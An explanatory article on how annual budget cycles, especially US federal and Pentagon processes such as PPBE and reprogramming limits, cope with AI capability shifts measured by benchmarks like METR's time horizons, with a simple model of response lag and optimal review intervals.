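# Annual budgets and fast AI progress: how organisations respond to changes that arrive between planning cycles

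## Why organisations plan by the year

Nearly all governments and most companies use annual budgeting, which means deciding their spending once a year for the year ahead. Each annual cycle of planning, approval and spending largely settles which projects go ahead, how many people the organisation may hire and what it may buy. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains this arrangement because AI systems now change markedly within months. A capability shift is a change in these systems' abilities or cost that is large enough to make an existing plan wrong. Out-of-cycle reprioritisation means moving money, staff or deadlines to a new purpose before the next planning round.

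The US government faced this problem in spring 2026, midway through a spending year that had begun the previous October on plans departments started drafting in spring 2024. In early April, the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can rapidly find exploitable flaws in computer networks. Anthropic held it back from general release because it could also help attackers. Two months later, several of the officials who run federal departments' networks still had no access to the model, or no instructions for using it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). The article relies on five anonymous sources, who did not fully agree. One described officials as "arbitrarily blocked" by the White House's cyber office, while another said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access.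 *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, got full access only around 10 June and also lacked clear guidance.

Departments in these accounts lacked permission, and nobody blamed a shortage of money. But a department with permission would next have needed a contract, and then money for the model and for staff to check and repair whatever it found. One of the five sources raised the need for this staff work, warning that access alone was no "magical silver bullet".

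### Budget, procurement and compliance calendars

The budget calendar sets when money becomes available and when it runs out. Under the procurement calendar, officials write down what they need, suppliers bid, and the signed contract runs for a fixed term with set renewal dates. The compliance calendar lists when an organisation must audit, certify, report or fix something, and when its security approvals expire. Finance, purchasing and security offices usually keep these calendars separately, and the dates rarely line up.

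A US federal agency needs a contract as well as money to buy an AI product. If the money is good for one year only, the agency loses it unless it signs a contract by 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. The security office must also approve the product before the agency can use it. Most commercial AI models reach federal agencies as cloud services, which get this approval through FedRAMP, a government-wide security review. An agency may try a service that lacks full approval for up to 12 months. After that the temporary permission ends, unless the supplier is already on its way to full approval.

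For *Cloud Computing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked senior officials at 24 agencies about buying cloud services. Fifteen agencies reported trouble obtaining authorised services, and 15 blamed outdated purchasing rules. Ten of the agencies that complained about the rules had struggled to write contracts for pay-per-use pricing, where the bill changes every month. Such pricing also makes budgeting harder. Commerce Department officials said that usage was so uncertain in the first years after a move to the cloud that the department might not have the funds for an overrun. These are officials' own complaints, mostly about the rules as they stood in March 2025, but GAO concluded that the rewrite of the rules later that year left the main gaps open. For example, the rules still did not define cloud computing.

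### The government year and the company year

A US federal budget takes far longer to make than a company's. The federal dates below follow the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*. The company dates are typical for a firm whose financial year matches the calendar year.

| Step | US government, fiscal 2028 | Company, calendar 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Spring 2026: the White House budget office (OMB) sends departments instructions | Summer 2027: executives set targets for revenue, cost and profit |
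| Bids | September 2026: departments submit requests | September–October 2027: departments bid for money and staff |
| Review | Autumn 2026: OMB examiners revise the requests and hand them back ("passback") | October–November 2027: finance staff challenge the bids and add them up |
| Approval | From February 2027: the President proposes a budget; Congress works on 12 spending bills | December 2027: the board approves the budget |
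| Spending | 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028 | January to December 2028 |
| Checking | After September 2028: auditors and congressional committees review the spending | Monthly variance reports; outside auditors in early 2029 |

A variance report compares what a department spent with what it planned to spend, and the manager has to explain the gap. Other governments start their budget years on other dates (Britain and Japan on 1 April, Australia on 1 July) but follow much the same sequence of steps.

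Congress approves federal spending by passing an appropriation, a law that permits a body to spend a given sum for a given purpose within a given period. OMB then releases the money in portions, by quarter or by project. After that, the department makes an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract, and pays later, sometimes in a later year. The US Department of Education's *Budget process* puts the whole process at about two and a half years, so officials are always working on three budgets at once. In spring 2027 they will be spending one, defending the next before Congress and starting to draft a third.

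Congress also often misses the start of the fiscal year. When fiscal 2026 began, it had passed none of the 12 annual spending bills and no continuing resolution, the stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate. Much of the government closed for 42 days. Congress cleared a stopgap for fiscal 2027 a month before the year began, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, but that law runs out on 11 December 2026. On 30 November the 12 bills were still unfinished, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described talk of a further stopgap into February or March. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2022), Congress in recent years has often finished the regular bills, or settled for a year-long stopgap, between December and May, so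 a department can be halfway through its year before its funding for the year is settled.

### What the yearly round is for

The oldest reason is legislative control. Under the Appropriations Clause of the US Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation "made by Law". An agency therefore can't spend money until Congress has agreed, even if the need is obvious or the President wants the spending.

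Agencies found a way round this in the nineteenth century. An agency would spend its year's money in a few months and then ask for more, leaving Congress to choose between paying and watching the service stop. The established name for this, used in a Congressional Research Service report on the Antideficiency Act, is "coercive deficiencies". Congress responded with the Act, whose earliest provisions date from 1870. Under it, an official may not commit the government to pay for anything unless an appropriation already covers it. *Antideficiency Act Background*, an older explainer, likens the appropriation to money in the bank, which must cover the cost in full before anyone promises payment. The Act also stops agencies from accepting unpaid work, except in emergencies that threaten life or property, because workers had later made claims that Congress felt bound to settle.

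GAO's *Antideficiency Act* lists suspension without pay, removal from office, fines and imprisonment as penalties for individuals, and the agency's head must report each violation to the President and Congress. This partly explains why a federal manager who sees a much better AI model in April does not order it and arrange the funding later.

Under the principle of annuality, permission to spend lasts for one year and then lapses, so the government has to ask the legislature again. Congress makes exceptions, granting some money for several years and some ("no-year" money) with no expiry date. Even an expired one-year appropriation stays open for five more years, but only to pay for commitments the agency made before it expired.

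A fixed budget round also lets decision-makers compare competing requests. In a budget season, a new AI tool competes with a roof repair and ten more nurses. When a request arrives alone in April, there is nothing to compare it with, so the decision depends mostly on how urgently its sponsor presses for it. Staff and suppliers benefit too, since people accept jobs and firms take on workers because they expect the year's plans to hold. Auditors also need a fixed plan to check spending against. If managers could rewrite the plan every month, the latest revision would hide any overspend.

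It is disputed whether these benefits carry over to AI. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community* grants that the rules promote careful spending and suit satellites and aircraft, whose specifications should change little over many years. But it argues that AI specifications are obsolete by the time the product arrives, and that money expiring every September pushes managers to spend before the technology is ready. The article therefore calls for no-year money, which does not expire, for AI in the intelligence agencies. This would weaken the leverage that annual budgets give legislators, because no expiry date would force a discussion of the spending. The article proposes to make up for this by changing how Congress oversees the agencies.

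### Small steps and sudden jumps

Yearly budget rounds matter more to AI because most of them don't start from scratch. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) that the largest influence on this year's budget is last year's. Nobody has time to re-examine every programme annually, so officials take the existing level as given and argue over a modest increase or cut, a practice known as incrementalism. Wildavsky drew on interviews with officials and on figures for 37 domestic agencies over twelve years. In about a third of cases an agency's funding changed by no more than 5% from one year to the next, and in just over half by no more than 10%.

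Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky then put the idea into equations in 1966, using 56 non-defence agencies from 1947 to 1963. In the simplest version an agency's request is last year's appropriation times a constant, plus some noise, and the new appropriation is the request times another constant, plus noise:

request(t) = a × appropriation(t−1) + noise
appropriation(t) = b × request(t) + noise

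Rules of this kind fitted most agencies closely. Critics fairly objected that an agency's total can stay steady while the programmes within it grow or shrink sharply, as when it halves one programme to pay for another.

Wildavsky's own figures also included a minority of very large changes, with a few agencies' budgets changing by half or more in a year. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory around such breaks. In case studies of American policy on nuclear power, pesticides and other issues, published in 1993, they found long periods of stability that ended in abrupt shifts. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They argued that leaders can attend to only a few things at once and that rules make change difficult, so institutions ignore most new information until pressure builds, and then overreact.

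In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) calculated the yearly percentage change in each spending category in many Western democracies and plotted how often each size of change occurred. The plot showed a tall spike near zero and far more huge changes than a bell curve, which many small independent adjustments would have produced. The researchers argued that the changes follow a power law, in which the share of changes larger than x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. This gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales.

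Some of the same researchers have since helped cast doubt on the exact formula. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned that such charts mislead, because other distributions can look straight on them too. This weakens the claim to a single mathematical law, but does much less to weaken the finding that budgets change very little in most years and occasionally change sharply.

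AI funding will probably arrive late and then rise sharply. If AI capabilities shift while a budget is in the "barely move" part of the pattern, funding rises by only a few per cent on the previous year, however important the shift is. This is an inference, because the studies cover public spending in general. They also use yearly totals, so they provide little evidence about changes made during the year.

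### Where ordinary flexibility ends

A response is out-of-cycle when it changes the approved purpose, amount, staffing or deadline before the next scheduled planning round. Anything the approved plan already allows a manager to do is ordinary flexibility, however quickly the manager does it. For example, a security team with a budget for "vulnerability scanning" can replace its old product with an AI model under the same spending ceiling without making an out-of-cycle change. Paying for the model from the travel budget would be out-of-cycle, because it moves money to a new purpose.

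Which changes managers can make without approval depends partly on how finely the budget divides the money. Carroll (2025), in *Capability-based budgeting meets the real world*, describes how even minor corrections to line-by-line budgets must go back through the finance office for approval. Carroll, who worked on budget reform at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, favours giving a whole service one pot of money instead of, say, 20 accounts, so that managers could routinely make trade-offs within it. Large shifts would still need outside review because of the limits on reprogramming (moving appropriated money from one purpose to another during the year).

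New laws can also be in-cycle or out-of-cycle. A supplemental, an extra appropriation outside the regular yearly bills, is clearly out-of-cycle. A continuing resolution is the regular round running late, and it mostly carries forward last year's priorities. But it can include exceptions, known as anomalies. Trapnell reported that the White House has asked for money in the December 2026 stopgap for its Golden Dome missile defence project and for fighting wildfires, among other things. An anomaly that pays for something new is an out-of-cycle response, even though it is part of an ordinary bill.

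Reserve funds, money set aside for events whose date and size nobody knows, are the hardest to classify as in-cycle or out-of-cycle spending. The legislature approves the total in the normal budget round, but someone has to decide between rounds which events to spend it on. Spending from the reserve therefore counts as out-of-cycle, even though it requires no new law.

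## How long money takes to follow a capability shift

The response lag is the whole time from a capability shift to a funded response in use. It has five stages. Someone has to notice the shift, the question then waits for the next decision point, and the approved money takes some months to become available, which is the lead time. After that the organisation signs a contract, and its staff put the purchase into use. The average lag is the sum of the stages:

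response lag = N + T/2 + L + C + U

Here N is the time to notice, T the interval between reviews, L the lead time, C the time to sign a contract and U the time to put the purchase into use, all in months.

### Where the months go

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and never evaluates some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic first let selected organisations use the model. A general score also does not show whether the model is better at an organisation's own work, so the organisation has to run its own trial.

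The T/2 term applies when shifts arrive at random moments and reviews come every T months. A shift that arrives just after a review waits nearly T months and one that arrives just before waits almost none, so the average wait is T/2, or six months for a yearly budget. Irregular reviews lengthen the average wait. If the gaps alternate between 6 and 18 months, they still average a year, but the average wait is 7.5 months because three-quarters of the shifts arrive in the long gap.

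Lead time depends on the length of the approval chain. On the calendars set out earlier, it is about 18 months from the first instructions for a US department and three or four months from the first bids for a company.

Suppose a company takes one month to notice a shift, three months to sign a contract and three months to train staff. If it reviews its budget yearly with a three-month lead time, its lag averages 16 months. Moving to quarterly reviews with a one-month lead time cuts the average to 9.5 months, seven of which are spent on noticing, contracting and training. Some delays also have no due date, such as the federal departments' wait for permission to use Mythos Preview.

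The same quantities determine the age of the plan behind current spending. A plan is L months old on the first day of spending and L + T months old on the last, when the next plan takes over. Its average age in use is therefore L + T/2 months.

### How fast AI models improve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays experienced engineers to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of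 similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

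ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then reach the goal efficiently. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A plan written in March that assumed AI could not handle such problems would have been wrong by November, within a single budget year.

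### What a plan misses while it ages

If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) over m months. The Pentagon's planning process needs a lead time of roughly 24 months. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, that is 6.7 doublings, so horizons would grow about 100-fold between the decision and the first day of spending. The table adds half the review interval to each lead time to show growth over a plan's average age in use.

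| Arrangement | Lead time (months) | Review interval (months) | Average age of plan (months) | Growth, 3.6-month doubling | Growth, 4.2-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year lead, yearly review | 24 | 12 | 30 | about 320-fold | about 140-fold |
| Company with a yearly budget | 3 | 12 | 9 | about 6-fold | about 4-fold |
| Company with quarterly reviews | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | about 1.6-fold | about 1.5-fold |

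The last column uses the observed record. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The difference from 3.6 months is not surprising, since a trend fitted to many models need not match a line between two end points, and these two come from different sets of tasks. Over the 24-month lead, however, the slower rate gives about 50-fold growth instead of 100-fold.

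The pace has also varied. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and at that rate a two-year lead covers less than 16-fold growth. There are signs that progress has sped up since. METR estimated, in a study of Anthropic summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because the published version is heavily redacted.

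Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to plan around these readings. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out, only two and a half months after a predecessor with a five-hour horizon, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra considered the January forecasts much too conservative. But the statistical range around the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November reading of up to 27 hours was close to Cotra's original guess. The two readings come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an organisation that had abandoned its plan in March would probably have overreacted.

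### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more useful work

The growth factors above describe performance on a test with known weaknesses. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers really need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table depends only on the doubling time, so this criticism affects it less than it affects the 27-hour figure.

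Equal multiples of a time horizon also need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption held fairly well, so this problem applies more to the early record than to the growth since March 2025. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. On that view, a budget office cannot work out how much more a model is worth from a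 100-fold longer horizon.

Models do much worse in tests on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmarks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Checking is much harder where success is vague or slow to confirm.

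Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an estimated horizon for the leading models with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in-house. The estimate for 1 September was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is harsher than it should be, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a composite of other benchmarks, not measured by METR. But OpenAI's in-house horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations implied. A planner should therefore treat the growth factors as a warning that a plan's assumptions may be out of date, but they are a poor guide to how much more to spend.

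### How often to review the plan

Frequent reviews keep a plan fresh, but each one takes up staff time and unsettles people who have organised their work around the old plan. Suppose each review costs c, and a plan that is a months old loses the organisation k × a per month compared with an up-to-date one. The average age is L + T/2, so the average cost per month is

cost per month = c/T + k(L + T/2)

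Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −c/T² + k/2 = 0, and so

T* = √(2c/k)

Ford Harris found a formula of the same form in 1913 for how much stock a factory should order at a time, given a fixed cost per order and a cost of holding stock.

If each review costs a company $300,000 and its monthly losses rise by $50,000 for each month the plan ages, the best interval between reviews is √12, or about 3.5 months, so it should review roughly quarterly. The inputs do not need to be precise. Leaving lead time aside, reviews and staleness together cost about $173,000 a month at that interval and $200,000 at either two or six months. If the estimate of k, the rate at which losses grow, is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and this cost rises by 25%.

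Lead time appears in the cost, as the term kL, but not in the formula for T*. Even free, continuous reviews would not reduce kL. With a three-month lead, the company in the example pays $475,000 a month if it reviews yearly and about $323,000 at the best interval, a saving of about a third. With a 24-month lead, it pays $1,525,000 and about $1,373,000, a saving of only 10%. Cutting that lead from 24 months to 21 would save almost as much as moving from yearly reviews to the best interval. When lead times are long, more frequent reviews therefore reduce the cost by only a small proportion, unless a review can reopen decisions that are already in the pipeline.

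The straight-line loss is a simplification. If losses compound as AI improves, the best interval gets shorter and a long lead costs even more. Losses could also level off, for example once a rival has taken the customers a slow company was going to lose.

### Whether capability sets the pace

The value of k depends on how much a better AI model changes what an organisation should do, and researchers disagree about this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects on society depends more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made the historical case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published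 by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factories needed decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it, and in safety-critical fields the use of AI also trails its invention by decades.

On this view, most of the lag in the response-lag formula is U, the time to put a purchase into use. A hospital that finds money for a diagnostic model within weeks still has to test it on its own patients, train its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If that takes two years, faster budgeting saves little time. Money would do more good spent on speeding up those steps. Kapoor and colleagues draw much the same lesson from their medical example, asking how drug testing could become faster.

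This argument mainly covers an organisation's own use of AI, but other people do not wait for the organisation to act. Attackers can use new tools without going through procurement, rivals may adopt sooner, suppliers change their prices, and staff start using new tools whether or not anyone has approved them. Neely (2026), an adviser who largely agrees with Kapoor and colleagues, concedes in the essay *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that "the tools arrive anyway".

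For example, even a department that uses no AI now has to replace its encryption. In early December 2026, US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid switch to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197*. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said in a joint statement that there was no immediate threat to the public.

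Attackers face obstacles too, since a criminal group must still choose targets and turn a break-in into money. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did by holding back Mythos Preview, but this only helps organisations that can respond before the head start ends. Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

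Each view fits different decisions, which the formula for T* can roughly sort. Training staff, redesigning a service and replacing a records system mostly depend on how fast people can change, so a month's delay costs little. If k is $5,000 instead of $50,000 and a review still costs $300,000, the best interval between reviews is about 11 months, so a yearly budget is close to right. Repairing software flaws, replacing encryption and renegotiating AI contracts while prices fall depend on what outsiders do, so k is high and a yearly review comes too late. A hospital could sensibly plan the training for its diagnostic model once a year and review its money for security repairs every quarter.

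## Moving defence money in mid-year

The Pentagon fixes most of its spending about two years ahead, through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, introduced it in 1961 to tie yearly budgets to long-range military plans. The Pentagon can change its spending sooner in several ways, but Congress limits all of them.

### From a request to a contractor's account

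Suppose an Army programme manager decides in early 2026 that a system for analysing drone video needs a better AI model, but the current budget has no money for one. In the planning phase, the defence secretary's staff set out which threats and missions matter most. In programming, the manager's request goes into the Army's Program Objective Memorandum, a proposal for five years of spending, where it competes with the Army's other requests. The secretary's staff then review the proposals from all the services.

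In the budgeting phase, the Pentagon's comptroller (its chief financial officer) turns the first of the five years into a formal request for fiscal 2028, which goes through Congress on the usual federal calendar. The execution phase begins in October 2027 at the earliest. OMB releases the money, the comptroller passes it to the Army, and the programme office signs a contract. The contractor gets paid roughly two years after the manager first asked.

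The budget request can still change after the President submits it. In what insiders call "push-around", the deputy secretary and the comptroller work with the senior members of the appropriations committees to adjust the figures before Congress passes the final bill. Legislators can also add items of their own. Either route can cut the wait to months, but only for a need that arises at the right time of year and has powerful supporters.

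### Colours of money

Congress also divides defence money by type of activity into what officials call "colours of money". The three that matter most for technology are research and development, procurement, and operation and maintenance (O&M), which pays for fuel, repairs, training and other running costs. Research money generally lasts two years, procurement money three and O&M money one. Each colour contains many budget lines, with more than 1,800 for research alone.

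A separate account for each stage works for a tank, because engineers develop it, a factory builds it and mechanics maintain it. Software has no such stages, because the same programmers fix faults and add features, often in the same week. Pentagon rules nevertheless treat a fix as maintenance and a significant improvement as development. They also generally count modernisation costing under $350,000 as an operation and maintenance expense and anything above that as an investment, so the cost of an update can determine which account pays for it.

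AI models probably make it even harder to choose the right "colour" of money, meaning the category of appropriation. Retraining a model to correct its errors usually changes its abilities too, and nobody can say in advance how much of the cost is repair. An official who uses the wrong colour risks violating the Antideficiency Act. The military services also chose different colours for their software, which made it harder for them to develop it together.

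### The tools for moving money within the year

Miles and Lapadula (2026), in *Speed, Flexibility, and Transparency*, compared the ways round the two-year wait. With two co-authors, they interviewed former staff of the four congressional defence committees (armed services and appropriations, in each chamber), former Pentagon leaders and people from the defence industry. They then ranked each funding route on four metrics:

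- speed, from the moment the government recognises a need to the moment a contractor has the money
- flexibility, meaning how many uses the money can serve and how many people must approve a change
- how much the appropriations committees can see
- how much companies can see, and how many of them can compete

The rankings are based on judgement, because the team did not time a sample of transactions. The paper also has strong ties to industry. Miles works for an institute of the main defence trade association and Lapadula for a company that sells to the government, although one co-author spent years on the staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee.

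The table gives the terms of the main tools in fiscal 2026.

| Tool | Limit | Who decides | Speed | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below-threshold reprogramming | $15 million; for research and procurement lines, 20% of the line if that is less | Pentagon, which reports to Congress, usually quarterly | Among the fastest | Cannot start a programme |
| Above-threshold reprogramming | $6 billion across the department for the year | 12 officials, then four committees | Four to six months | Every addition needs an equal cut |
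| Software account (BA-08) | Set in each year's appropriation | Congress, in the normal round | About two years | Pilot programmes only |
| APFIT innovation fund | About $1 billion | Pentagon, after telling Congress | Projects chosen during the year | Few, production-ready products |
| Supplemental | Set by each law | Congress | Often weeks, once passed | Tied to listed purposes |
| Defense Modernization Account | $500 million a year, $1 billion in total | Pentagon, after 30 days' notice | Never used | Depends on offices giving up money |

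Below-threshold reprogramming is the usual way to move money mid-year. The limits apply to a line's total changes over the year, so a manager can't get around them by splitting one large move into several small ones. For research and procurement lines smaller than $75 million, the limit is 20% of the line. New AI projects often start in small lines, and an office with a $10 million research line can add only $2 million to it without asking Congress.

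Above the threshold, a request first needs signatures from seven officials in the military service, beginning with the programme manager, then four in the defence secretary's organisation and one at OMB. The four committees must then agree. This last requirement is mostly custom, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot override the executive without passing a law. The Pentagon follows it because the same committees write its next budget. The estimate of four to six months comes from the Section 809 Panel, an earlier expert group on defence purchasing. Former appropriations staff told the researchers that urgent, well-documented requests go faster.

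Even an approved request can hurt the office that gives up the money. Former Pentagon officials said that appropriators often cut such accounts the following year, reasoning that an account with money to spare did not need it. This gives managers a good reason to hide spare money. The Pentagon could also transfer only about 0.7% of the regular 2026 defence budget, which Hadley (2026) puts at $838.5 billion in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*.

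The software account, Budget Activity 8 (BA-08), is a pilot that began with the fiscal 2021 budget. It lets a programme pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from a single line. A manager with BA-08 money can therefore replace one AI model with another in mid-year without working out whether the change is a repair or an improvement, but still had to request the money about two years earlier.

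Congress funds APFIT (Accelerating the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies) without naming the projects, and officials pick them during the year. The Pentagon requested only $92 million of APFIT's $1 billion in fiscal 2026, and Congress supplied most of the rest. Its predecessor, the Rapid Innovation Fund, also depended on Congress. It received $250 million a year from 2011 to 2019, then ended after the Pentagon stopped asking for it. GAO attributed this partly to poor reporting, which may have left the department's leaders unaware of what the fund achieved.

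Money from supplemental appropriations moves quickly after Congress passes them, because each sum goes to a named account. By contrast, the services waited more than six months for the roughly $150 billion for defence in the 2025 reconciliation law, which Congress passed under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Companies could not tell whether that money added to the regular budget or replaced part of it.

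Congress created the Defense Modernization Account so that offices could save expiring money for modernisation and use it for up to three more years, but nobody has ever paid into it. Offices can transfer expiring money only in the last 30 days of the fiscal year, and by then most have found something else to buy. Programme managers also expect to lose control of any money they put in, and they get nothing in return for giving it up to benefit the whole department.

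The quickest route is private investment, which avoids the government's budget. A company that already has investors' money can start work before any official has found funds. Congress sees little or none of this, and it has trouble seeing below-threshold moves too. Push-around is one of the few routes that ranked high for speed, flexibility and visibility to appropriators, probably because the committees' leaders take part in the decision.

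Miles and Lapadula concluded that the main barrier to faster spending is lost trust between the Pentagon and the appropriators, and that the law and the budget's structure matter less. History partly supports this. Through the 1960s Congress gave the Pentagon large sums with no expiry date and let it move them fairly freely. Over the following decades it divided the money into ever narrower budget lines with expiry dates. In August 2000 a change to the Pentagon's financial rules required the four committees to approve in advance moves that had previously needed only notice. But limits that began in distrust, such as the 20% rule, still bind trustworthy managers and stay in force when relations improve.

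### What reformers asked for and what Congress enacted

A commission set up by Congress to study reform of PPBE, the Pentagon's budgeting process, delivered its final report in March 2024. It proposed replacing PPBE and reorganising the budget, along with smaller changes that could come sooner. These included keeping some operating money available for longer, raising the reprogramming thresholds, merging budget lines, letting any type of appropriation pay for software, and allowing transfers between research and procurement when a programme is ready to move from one to the other.

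The Pentagon adopted several of these ideas in its fiscal 2026 request, set out in the Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025). It proposed thresholds of $25 million for research, $30 million for O&M and $40 million for procurement, using the commission's method of scaling up the 2003 limits in line with spending. The Pentagon also asked for $100 million for early-stage science and technology, and for an end to the 20% rule, although the draft wording it attached still contained that rule.

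It also asked for two years, instead of one, to spend 5% of its operating money, which comes to about $14.5 billion across the 12 accounts listed. Managers now hold money back for late bills, because overspending would break the Antideficiency Act, and then hurry in September to spend what is left. A second year would let them carry that money over and spend it on something worthwhile.

The Army's "agile funding" pilot covered drones, defences against drones, and electronic warfare, where the technology changes within months. The Army would merge many small budget lines into a few large ones and move money freely among them. Congressional committees would no longer have to approve large changes, but the Army would give Congress 15 days' notice once the moves affecting a programme passed $50 million for procurement or $25 million for research.

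Congress granted little of this. Its authorisation law for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, set defence policy and approved about $901 billion, but authorisation laws do not supply the money. Congress finished the separate appropriations act that did so about four months into the fiscal year. It kept the thresholds at $15 million and, in the statement accompanying the act, rejected changes to the structure of appropriations. In April 2026 Miles and Lapadula still described O&M as one-year money. Their survey of the available tools, which does not aim to be complete, mentions neither the two-year operating funds nor the Army's new transfer power. Congress has also declined to expand the BA-08 pilot.

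The laws for fiscal 2027 are late. A University of Washington update on Congress from the summer reported that the House still hoped to pass its authorisation bill, H.R. 8800. Stopgap laws usually carry forward the previous year's conditions, so under the one now in force, the old reprogramming limits are likely to last until Congress agrees on a full-year bill.

The Pentagon can make some changes on its own. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the services to set up an Innovation Insertion Increment. Each new head of a portfolio of programmes would reserve this money for the last stage of development, when engineers integrate and test a product before troops use it. The increment does not begin until October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, and the appropriators still have to fund it. Miles and Lapadula suggest persuading them by capping it at about 20% of each portfolio and reporting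 on it as strictly as on BA-08.

### The appropriators' case

Appropriators base their argument on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. When the Pentagon moves money, it doesn't buy something that legislators voted to fund. If it could do this freely, their vote on each budget line would be little more than advice.

They also hold that the department already has the powers it needs. The statement accompanying the 2026 act says this directly, and former appropriations staff told the researchers that officials ask for new flexibility because they don't know their own financial rules well enough. The unused Defense Modernization Account supports this view. So does BA-08, where the Pentagon asked to add programmes without adequate quantitative evidence that the existing ones did better than software programmes under the ordinary accounts.

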